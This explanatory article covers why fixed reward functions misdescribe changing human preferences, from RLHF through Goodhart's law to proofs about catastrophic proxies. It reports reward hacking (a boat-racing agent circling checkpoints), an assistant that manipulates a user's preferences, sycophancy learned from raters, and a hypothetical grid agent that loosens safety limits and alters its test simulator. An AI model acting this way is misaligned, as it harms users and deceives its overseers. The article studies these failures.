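# Why fixed reward functions fail to track changing human preferences

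## What a reward function is and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get as high a score as it can. The reward function is the rule that assigns a score to each step or outcome, and it stands in for what the designers or users actually want. Some of the behaviour of recommender systems, robots and chatbots such as ChatGPT comes from this kind of training.

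Most of these systems use a single reward function that stays fixed once training begins, but people recover from illnesses, change their minds, and sometimes come to want different things because of the system they are using. A reward function can misdescribe a person from the start, or it can describe her well at first and become wrong as she changes. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the other.

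### States, actions and total reward

The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2026) introduces the parts of an MDP with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are switching the heater on or off. The transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action; here, the physics of the room determines these probabilities. The reward function is +1 when the temperature is within 2°F of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise". The horizon is the number of steps whose reward counts.

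The system searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, $H$ is the horizon, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the possible random outcomes when the system follows $\pi$. Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so near rewards weigh more than distant ones.

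Suppose the room starts at 65°F and the heater adds 2°F a step. Over four steps, the readings are 65, 67, 69 and 71, and the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 2. With a horizon of two steps, heating the room and leaving it cold both earn 0. With three steps, heating earns 1 and is the better choice. The best policy can therefore depend on the horizon, even when the reward function stays the same.

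The household's preference for 70°F enters the formula only through $R$, which is set once. If the household comes to prefer 66°F, the thermostat still receives the maximum reward for keeping the room at 70°F, even though nobody finds that temperature comfortable.

### Where reward functions come from

Designers can write the reward function by hand, as with the thermostat. This works well where the goal is easy to state and measure, such as maximising a game score or keeping a pole upright. Elsewhere, the system may earn reward in a way the designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an agent that does this is often optimising exactly the objective its designers specified.

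Companies that recommend videos or films mostly base the reward on what users do. YouTube's best-known change of objective came around 2011–2012, when it moved from click-through rate to watch time and session length. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives two explanations for the move: clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and watch time converts directly into advertising impressions. Researchers have not settled whether watch time tracks satisfaction better than clicks do, or whether it favours videos that hold people's attention but that they do not value afterwards.

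Recent systems use more than click counts. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a reward for Pinterest that adds up the saves, long clicks and closeups that follow a recommendation during the rest of the session, giving less weight to later ones. *GenRec* (2026) describes how Netflix weights each training example by how strongly its type of engagement is associated with long-term outcomes, such as members returning to the service. These are probably better proxies than raw clicks, but they still infer what users want from what they do.

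Hardly anyone can write down what makes a language model's answer good, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these picks, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, Lambert reports that OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts and then used it to train the language model on 31,000.

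The usual link between picks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Developers fit the model by finding the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, which means minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all pairs. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one on the screen, so it may not be good.

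### The assumption of one stable function

Using a reward function assumes that one function describes what a person wants and will still do so next year, whether the rewards come from a designer, from clicks or from annotators. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds versions of this assumption in RLHF, recommender systems and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. According to the paper, aligning a system with such rewards assumes preferences that are "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial".

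These methods allow for mistakes. The most common model of human choice, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice $c$ proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$, where $U$ is the person's utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches perfect choice. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula is again Bradley-Terry. But the model treats mistakes as random variation around a fixed $U$.

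Engineers have decent reasons for using reward functions. One is the reward hypothesis, computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2004 proposal that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that a set of goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single number cannot represent goals that a person cannot compare, or cannot measure on a common scale. These restrictions matter little for many engineering tasks.

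The mathematics also depends on stability. Lambert explains that the MDP's performance guarantees hold for environments whose workings do not change, and under the theory the same action in the same state earns the same reward every time. Collecting human comparisons can also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which discourages repeating it, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticises the resulting reliance on a snapshot from a single session. Assuming fixed preferences often does no harm, because an episode in RLHF usually has one step, a prompt and an answer, and people's tastes change little in between.

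### Four ways to get Alice wrong

Problems start when a system deals with the same person for months. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The example covers both a change in Alice's preferences and an assistant that causes such a change. With small additions, it also covers objectives that were wrong from the start.

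Here $R^*$ denotes the reward function that would capture what Alice values, and $\hat{R}$ denotes the proxy objective her assistant works from. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the gap between them as $\hat{R}(s,a) - R^*(s,a)$, and any such gap is misspecification. Nobody can observe $R^*$ directly, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has only one such function.

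The first kind of error is an incomplete objective. Suppose a developer rewards the assistant for meals low in salt, sugar and calories, but Alice also cares about what food costs and about eating with her children. The reward was wrong from the start because it omits both, although it may treat salt correctly. More nutritional data would only make the measurements of the same three quantities more exact. To fix the function, someone has to think of the missing terms and add them. Until then, the assistant may sacrifice much of what the function omits for a little more of what it counts, a danger that several theorems make precise.

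Suppose the assistant instead learns from Alice's orders. On eight nights out of ten, when it is late and she is tired, she picks pizza over soup, then regrets it the next morning. A Bradley-Terry fit gives pizza a reward $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ points higher than soup's. Ten thousand more nights would narrow the uncertainty in that estimate to a few hundredths, but soup should still have the higher reward. This biased objective was wrong from the start, and more data of the same kind only makes the developers more confident in the wrong number, because averaging over many nights removes random errors but not a consistent bias.

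Alice's situation is common. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) observes that platforms look at what users do to learn what they want. In its model, users who choose inconsistently can spend long sessions on a platform and get very little out of them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the signals platforms use, which disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Asking Alice in the morning would provide a different kind of data, which might help.

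An obsolete objective was once correct but no longer matches the person's preferences. In January the assistant questions Alice when she is rested, and correctly learns that she prefers soup to pasta nine times in ten. By June she has recovered and taken up long-distance running, and she prefers pasta nine times in ten. The assistant did not cause this change, which is an example of preference drift. Fresh answers to the same questions will correct the objective, provided the developers stop using the old ones. If they pool equal numbers of answers from January and June, soup wins half the time and the fitted difference in reward between soup and pasta is zero. The model then represents Alice as indifferent between the two, which she was not in either month.

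Drift and bias can be hard to tell apart. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells an assistant to disregard her earlier request and order fast food. She may have changed her mind, or she may be having a bad evening, and the order looks the same in the data either way. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues for collecting records that follow one person over a long period because they can help distinguish the two.

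In the remaining case, the assistant changes Alice. Carroll and colleagues imagine that developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly without guilt. It is hard to say whether this objective was ever right. The assistant may have measured her satisfaction accurately throughout, yet the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified by the outcome. More data will not fix the objective, because the new data come from Alice after the assistant has changed her, and she now approves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, a system that shapes what people want can pass it as well as one that respects them.

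The data don't show what preferences Alice would have developed if the assistant had done nothing. The assistant's influence is the difference between those preferences and the ones she actually developed. This influence isn't necessarily bad, because Alice asked for help with her habits, and an assistant that made no difference to her would not have been much use.

All four are faults in the reward function, but a system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations of this. In one, an agent earned its reward for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had been during training.

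### A model in which the person can change

An ordinary MDP cannot represent Alice's recovery or the soothing assistant as changes in what she wants, because $R$ is one fixed function. Carroll and colleagues therefore extend it to the Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, which they go on to use to show that common training methods can reward a system for influencing people. They write it as

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

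- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, as before: what is in Alice's kitchen, the time of day, what she has eaten.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states she can be in. Each $\theta$ in it takes in everything about her that affects how she judges a step, so it covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions: suggest a recipe, place an order, refuse one, reassure her.
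- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the joint transition function. It gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together, given the present ones and the action.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward function that goes with $\theta$. There is one for every cognitive state.

If the assistant orders a burger, Alice might score that step −1 when her cognitive state is worried and +1 when it is content, even though the burger is the same. If $\Theta$, the set of cognitive states, has only one member, the model is an ordinary MDP.

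Drift and influence differ in $\mathcal{T}$. If the course of $\theta$ depends on the assistant's actions, directly or through the states they bring about, the assistant can influence Alice. Otherwise, Alice is changing by herself, which is drift. Incomplete and biased objectives are a different kind of error, in which the developers have misjudged $R_\theta$ for Alice's current $\theta$. They would have misjudged it even if she never changed.

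The modeller partly decides what counts as a change in $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would return for her in her present condition. If that technique cannot separate hunger from taste, it will return a new function after each meal. They think that a full stomach or a new belief about the world should generally not count as a change of reward function, but they concede that separating such things from preferences is very hard.

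Carroll and colleagues argue that making $\theta$ part of the state, and keeping one reward function that depends on it, does not settle which preferences should count. On the most natural reading, the enlarged MDP scores each step by the preferences Alice has at that step. This is already a choice among several, and it can favour the soothing assistant. The burger that pleases content Alice still earns −1 from the Alice who asked for help, so someone must decide which Alice's preferences to use before adding up the rewards.

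## Incomplete objectives: what happens to the things left out

Suppose for now that Alice never changes, so nobody has to choose between her earlier and later preferences. Her assistant can still serve her badly if its reward leaves out the price of food and meals with her children. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which a system that keeps improving the things its reward includes will eventually use up the things it omits, leaving the person worse off than before the system started.

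### A world with limited resources

In their model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute the person values. Her utility $U(s)$, which corresponds to $R^*$, rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are scarce, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. The constraint function $C$ rises with every attribute because more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$.

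The person cannot change the world herself, so she has a system do it and gives it a proxy objective $\tilde{U}$ that includes only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The system changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as close as it can get to its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the system gets there, so their results cover any optimisation method that reaches that point.

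Their Theorem 1 shows that if a system settles on some final state $s^*$, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, then every omitted attribute ends at its minimum value, $s^*_k = b_k$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has reached the best state for its proxy, but some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that the system could use to increase an attribute the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, since the proxy doesn't include the omitted attribute, so the system could not have been in the best state.

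Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of engagement ($B$), the diversity of content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). True utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, which stands for users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise $A + B$. The feed was chronological or random before, with plenty of diversity and well-being. Putting illustrative numbers on this, with a floor of zero for each attribute, gives the following path:

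| State $(A, B, C, D)$ | Proxy $A+B$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the path, true utility rises with the proxy. Then it starts to fall, and by (7, 7, 1, 1) the whole gain is gone. The last step adds about 0.14 to the proxy and lowers true utility by nearly 2 points. A designer who watches only the proxy sees it rise all the way from 2 to 14.1 and can't tell that the place to stop was 10.

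The turning point comes from what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the extra utility from spending a little more of the scarce resource on one attribute:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

In the recommender, this sensitivity equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources towards the first pair makes sense. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1. Beyond that point the resources would do more good in diversity and well-being, but the system keeps moving them to revenue and engagement quality because its proxy gives the other two attributes no value.

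Theorem 1 does not by itself mean that the person loses overall. If the platform had started at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a utility of 12, the same final state would have raised utility to 14.1, even with no diversity.

### When the loss has no limit

The recommender's losses stop when diversity and well-being reach zero. In a smaller example with two attributes, $a$ and $b$, losses can grow without limit. Let true utility be $a + b$, let the constraint be $e^a + e^b \le 2$, and let the proxy be $a$ alone. The world starts at (0, 0), the best available state.

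| Proxy $a$ | Omitted attribute $b$ | True utility $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| 0.6 | −1.73 | −1.13 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 |
| 0.693 | −8.13 | −7.44 |

The proxy can never rise by more than $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, however long the system runs. As its gain approaches that figure, $b$ falls without limit, and true utility falls with it. While the proxy's gain grows from 0.69 to 0.693, the person's true utility falls by more than 3 points.

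Theorem 2 gives the general condition for losses like this. Suppose that for every level $u$, the set of possible states with utility at least $u$ is compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Then, for any level $u$, however low, a system optimizing any incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it mentions will eventually bring utility down to $u$ or below (or at least keep returning it there), provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The converse also holds, so if every such proxy can lower utility this far, the sets must be compact.

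For any utility level $u$, the set of states with at least that much utility is compact, so one of them gives the proxy its highest value within the set. From that state, the system can raise the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy counts. These higher proxy values are available only outside the set, so a system that keeps raising its proxy must eventually push utility below $u$.

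Compactness fails when the person can keep trading one thing for another forever without losing utility. If the constraint in the small example were $a + b \le 0$, the system could raise $a$ to a million and lower $b$ to minus a million, and utility would still be zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and shrinks to zero as the person gets more of it, if utility and constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if increasing any attribute always takes at least some fixed amount of resources. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The exponential example fails the resource condition, since raising $b$ takes almost no resources when $b$ is very low, but the loss there is still unlimited.

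Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also present the recommender as an instance of Theorem 2. This is a little generous, because a sum of squares rises with each attribute only if the attributes can't go below zero. With that floor in place, maximising the proxy lowers utility only to 14.1.

### Which real systems meet the conditions

NeurIPS published its referees' reports on *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). The referees found the proofs sound, but one thought that the results depended heavily on the assumption that utility strictly increases in every attribute, and that a casual reader might take the results to be more general than they are.

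A recommender fits the assumption of strict trade-offs fairly well, because a slot on the screen that shows one video cannot show another. But a platform that is not yet making the best use of its slots can improve several things at once, for instance by predicting better which videos people will value. A thermostat does not fit the assumption, because it earns its full reward anywhere within 2°F of the target. Once the room is warm enough, burning more fuel earns it nothing more, so Theorem 1 does not apply. Optimizing a proxy that reaches a maximum and stays there puts much less pressure on whatever the proxy omits.

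Theorem 2 also requires an omitted good that can fall very far, and many cannot. A feed cannot be less diverse than one video repeated forever, and Alice cannot eat fewer than zero meals with her children. Her spending can take her into debt, but only until the bank refuses her card. A lower limit may not be much comfort, though, because what matters in practice is how bad things are when the system reaches it, and for a patient's health the limit is death.

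Endless optimisation is the least realistic condition for most current products. Engineers test their systems, watch for complaints and change the objective, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that well-chosen updates can prevent the loss. One NeurIPS referee objected that ordinary engineering already works this way, because people build and check an objective for one limited task. The same referee doubted that general-purpose systems would ever exist, which is less plausible now that companies sell models that write software and use tools.

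It is hard to name a system in use that clearly meets every condition of Theorem 2. It is easier to find an example that fits Theorem 1. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent earned reward from checkpoints along the course, and it learned to circle endlessly collecting them and never finish the race. Circling took time away from racing, training ran long enough for the agent to find the loop, and the omitted good, finishing, fell to its minimum. The harm was small because it was a game.

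One possible remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy omits. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the recommender, however, holding diversity and well-being at 7 prevents revenue and engagement quality from rising above 1 each, so true utility would stay at 16 when it could have reached 20. A NeurIPS referee also pointed out that if a tree is growing nearby and the proxy omits its height, the system has to keep cutting the tree to stop its height from changing.

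### Goodhart's law

The rise and fall of true utility in the recommender is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the idea to a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularized. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in machine learning, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but the system later reaches unfamiliar kinds of output whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

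Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems give one mechanism for this, in which the system takes resources from what it does not count. Other researchers have looked for a description that does not depend on any mechanism. They write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the gap between $M$ and $G$. Suppose a company tries a huge number of feeds and keeps only those that score above a threshold $m$. Raising $m$ means optimising harder, and the researchers ask how this changes the average of $G$ among the remaining feeds.

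A feed can get an extreme score because it is extremely good or because the gap between its score and its true value is extremely large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the gap, or how quickly very large gaps become rare. If very large gaps remain fairly common, raising the required score mostly selects feeds whose scores overstate their value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

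Majka and El-Mhamdi refine this into four cases:

- **No Goodhart effect:** the measure stays positively correlated with the goal, and the average of $G$ climbs to its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation fades to zero, but the average of $G$ still climbs to its maximum.
- **Weak:** the average of $G$ stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the average of $G$ falls towards its minimum.

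If the goal $G$ and the gap $\xi$ follow uncorrelated bell curves with variances of 4 and 1, the average of $G$ when the measure exceeds a high bar $m$ is roughly $0.8m$, so raising the bar keeps helping. In another case, the goal rarely takes extreme values, the gap often does, and large gaps tend to come with low values of the goal. The average of $G$ then shrinks roughly as $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible gap and a higher $b$ makes very large gaps rarer. With $b = 3$, doubling the bar cuts the average to a quarter. A higher $b$ makes the goal fall faster here, even though very large gaps are rarer. How the gap and the goal move together can therefore matter as much as how often large gaps occur.

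Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out. They add that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, since that would require writing down $G$, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They seem right about the breaking point, and the recommender's steadily rising proxy is a small example of the problem. But although not knowing the shape of the gap is a reason to be careful, it doesn't make the worst shape likely.

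### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to quantify how much a designer would have to tell a system to make its objective safe, a question Goodhart's law leaves open. They study consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome and not how the system reached it. Their alternative is an objective that judges actions directly, as when a system is trained to imitate what people do. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but it also rewards strategies that no designer would have thought to rule out.

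Their true reward $r^*$ lies between −1 and 1, so the argument needs no unlimited losses. It rests on two baselines:

- **Contemporary value, $V_0$:** the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about either the environment or what the designer wants. A humanoid robot that runs an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
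- **Primordial value, $\overline{V}$:** the best expected true reward from competently maximising a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that pursues the output of a random neural network would rearrange the world to suit it, and people would probably not like the result.

Marklund and colleagues consider settings where $V_0$ is well above zero, while $\overline{V}$ and the spread of outcomes around it, $\overline{\sigma}$, are close to zero. They pick a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2$ and $V_0$, and call any expected performance below it a catastrophe. In this technical sense, a catastrophe is much worse than leaving things alone, but need not be the worst possible result.

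Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective rewards it for reducing outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. To keep passing the tests, it changes the simulator. Both measures improve while the risk of a huge blackout grows. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent taking random actions would struggle to get a single code change accepted. The utility company could patch this failure once someone noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

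Their first theorem applies under these conditions:

- The agent knows how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward $\hat{r}$.
- The designer fixes $\hat{r}$ beforehand, so it contains no information about the environment beyond what $r^*$ already carries.
- The true rewards are independent of which results the agent is able to bring about.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
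- Primordial value is not negative.

For expected performance to reach the safety threshold, the proxy must then satisfy

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; \mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

The left side is how much information the proxy carries about the true reward, in bits. On the right, $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. The other factor, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as the primordial value approaches zero.

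The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. Identifying one safe outcome does not help if the agent cannot bring it about, so the proxy must also rank a second choice correctly, and a third, and so on. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the agent will go through about a million of them before it finds one it can reach, and the proxy has to be right about most of those.

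Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a billion. The divergence is then about 4 bits and the bound is 4 billion bits (half a gigabyte). A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so supplying that much information would take at least four billion human comparisons. A model may also learn a good deal from its training text about what people want, which would reduce the number of comparisons needed.

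Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for the coding agent, perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure is doubtful because that is how much it takes to describe an outcome completely, while the number of bits needed to pick out a safe one depends only on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough. With the threshold at 0.5, the divergence would reach a terabyte only if $\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2$ were around $2^{-1.6 \times 10^{13}}$. The bound could still be prohibitive if $p$ is small enough, but nobody has measured $p$ for a real system.

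The most questionable condition is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this condition, knowing that Alice likes lentil soup provides no information about whether she would like the same soup with slightly less pepper. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into independent groups, with every outcome in a group having the same reward. The bound has the same form, but $p$ now refers to reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that $p$ can still be tiny, using a case where the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. With broader groups, $p$ might not be tiny. If one group contained every future in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt, a capable agent could nearly always reach some member of it, and $1/p$ would be close to 1. Much of the disagreement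 about this argument is therefore about how well a system can generalise from the judgements it has seen to outcomes that nobody has judged.

### Limiting the system instead

If an objective cannot contain enough information, a designer can make the system pursue it less hard. Marklund and colleagues prove a result that they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from $P_0$, a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose a new distribution over policies, $P$, that maximises

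$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat{r}] - \mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

The second term penalises moving away from $P_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. At zero pressure the agent stays at $P_0$, and at very high pressure it is close to a full maximiser. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes and that the best uninformed policies are not always equally good in the true environment. Then for any information budget, however small, some proxy within that budget and some level of pressure together achieve more than the contemporary value.

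The theorem guarantees that a suitable pair exists, but a designer's particular proxy may not be suitable, and the proof doesn't show how to find the right $\lambda$ without knowing $r^*$. The improvement over the contemporary value could also be slight. Developers do something similar when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version or stop training early. Both methods sacrifice some of the benefit that a more capable system might have provided.

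### Systems that do not fully maximise

Marklund and colleagues assume that an agent finds the best policy for its proxy, but real training does not achieve this. Maier and colleagues list three reasons: the network cannot represent every possible policy, it learns from a finite sample of situations, and training stops before it finds the best settings. They do not find this reassuring, because the system may end up with a goal that differs from both the proxy and what the developers wanted. Marklund and colleagues point out a further gap in their own argument. Developers usually train a system, freeze it and then release it, so it is not explicitly optimising anything while people use it. They leave to future work whether such a system might still behave as if it were.

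*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far current models fall short of pursuing a goal consistently. The researchers gave models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into bias, which repeats across attempts as it would in a system that steadily pursued the wrong goal, and variance, which changes each time. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

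In the "Hot Mess" paper, Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the LessWrong user RobertM, objects that the paper's technical measure of incoherence doesn't match the ordinary meaning of the word. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, adds that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. The models also date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them.

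The measure also gives only the share of error due to variance, which limits what it can show about wrong goals. That share rises from 50% to 75% if bias falls from 8 to 2 while variance falls from 8 to 6, but it rises by the same amount if bias stays at 8 and variance triples. In the second case, the model's systematic error is as large as before. Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on reward hacking and misspecified goals relatively more important. An erratic recommender that moves resources towards revenue on average will still drain diversity from the feed if it runs for long enough, because the random moves tend to cancel out while the average shift accumulates.

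## Biased objectives: when feedback misreports what people value

An objective that leaves nothing out can still weigh things wrongly if the feedback behind it is biased.

Suppose Alice shows a chatbot her plan to open a running shop. A candid reply that points out the plan's flaws is worth 1.0 to her, and a flattering reply is worth 0.6. The developers ask raters to score both. Each score equals the reply's true worth plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, but the raters also add 0.5 for flattery. The candid reply therefore averages 1.0 and the flattering one 1.1. The chance that the flattering reply gets the higher average depends on the number of ratings:

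| Ratings of each reply | Random error only | Random error plus 0.5 for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 53% |
| 10 | 19% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 76% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 99% |

A thousand ratings will almost certainly put the two replies in the right order if the errors are random, but will almost certainly put the flattering reply first if raters favour flattery. With a smaller flattery bonus of 0.3, the candid reply would still have scored higher, 1.0 to 0.9. A bias reverses the order of two replies only when it exceeds the real difference between them, so it is most likely to misorder replies of similar quality.

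Training then enlarges the error. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{\lambda \hat{r}}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, where $\lambda$ is again the optimisation pressure. Suppose the model starts by giving each reply half the time. The flattering reply's small lead of 0.1 in the raters' scores raises its share to 73% at $\lambda = 10$ and to over 99% at $\lambda = 50$. At the higher pressure, the average worth of the replies falls from 0.8 to about 0.6.

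Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour replies that agree with the user over more truthful ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarise evidence that raters encourage it. Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training amplifies such a preference. To a first approximation, the model drifts towards agreement if, before training starts, its agreeing replies score higher on average than its other replies.

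### Where the bias comes from

Like flattery, impulsive choices can make feedback misleading. Alice's assistant, for example, treats her impulsive late-night pizza orders as considered choices. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines what users can do about this themselves. In Shirali's model, a user's deliberate "system 2" decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive "system 1" decides for how long, while the platform aims for long engagement.

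In one of Shirali's examples, a user wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to eight songs in a row when the platform plays the singer, but only four when it plays calm music. The platform will prefer the singer unless she refuses him more than half the time, because accepting him half the time still averages four songs. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only a user who looks far enough ahead will find this worthwhile. A more short-sighted user ends up serving the platform's objective. Adding a button that lets her signal disinterest with only slight inconvenience can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to look. The result is theoretical and assumes that the platform responds perfectly to its users' strategies, but it suggests a simple design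 change.

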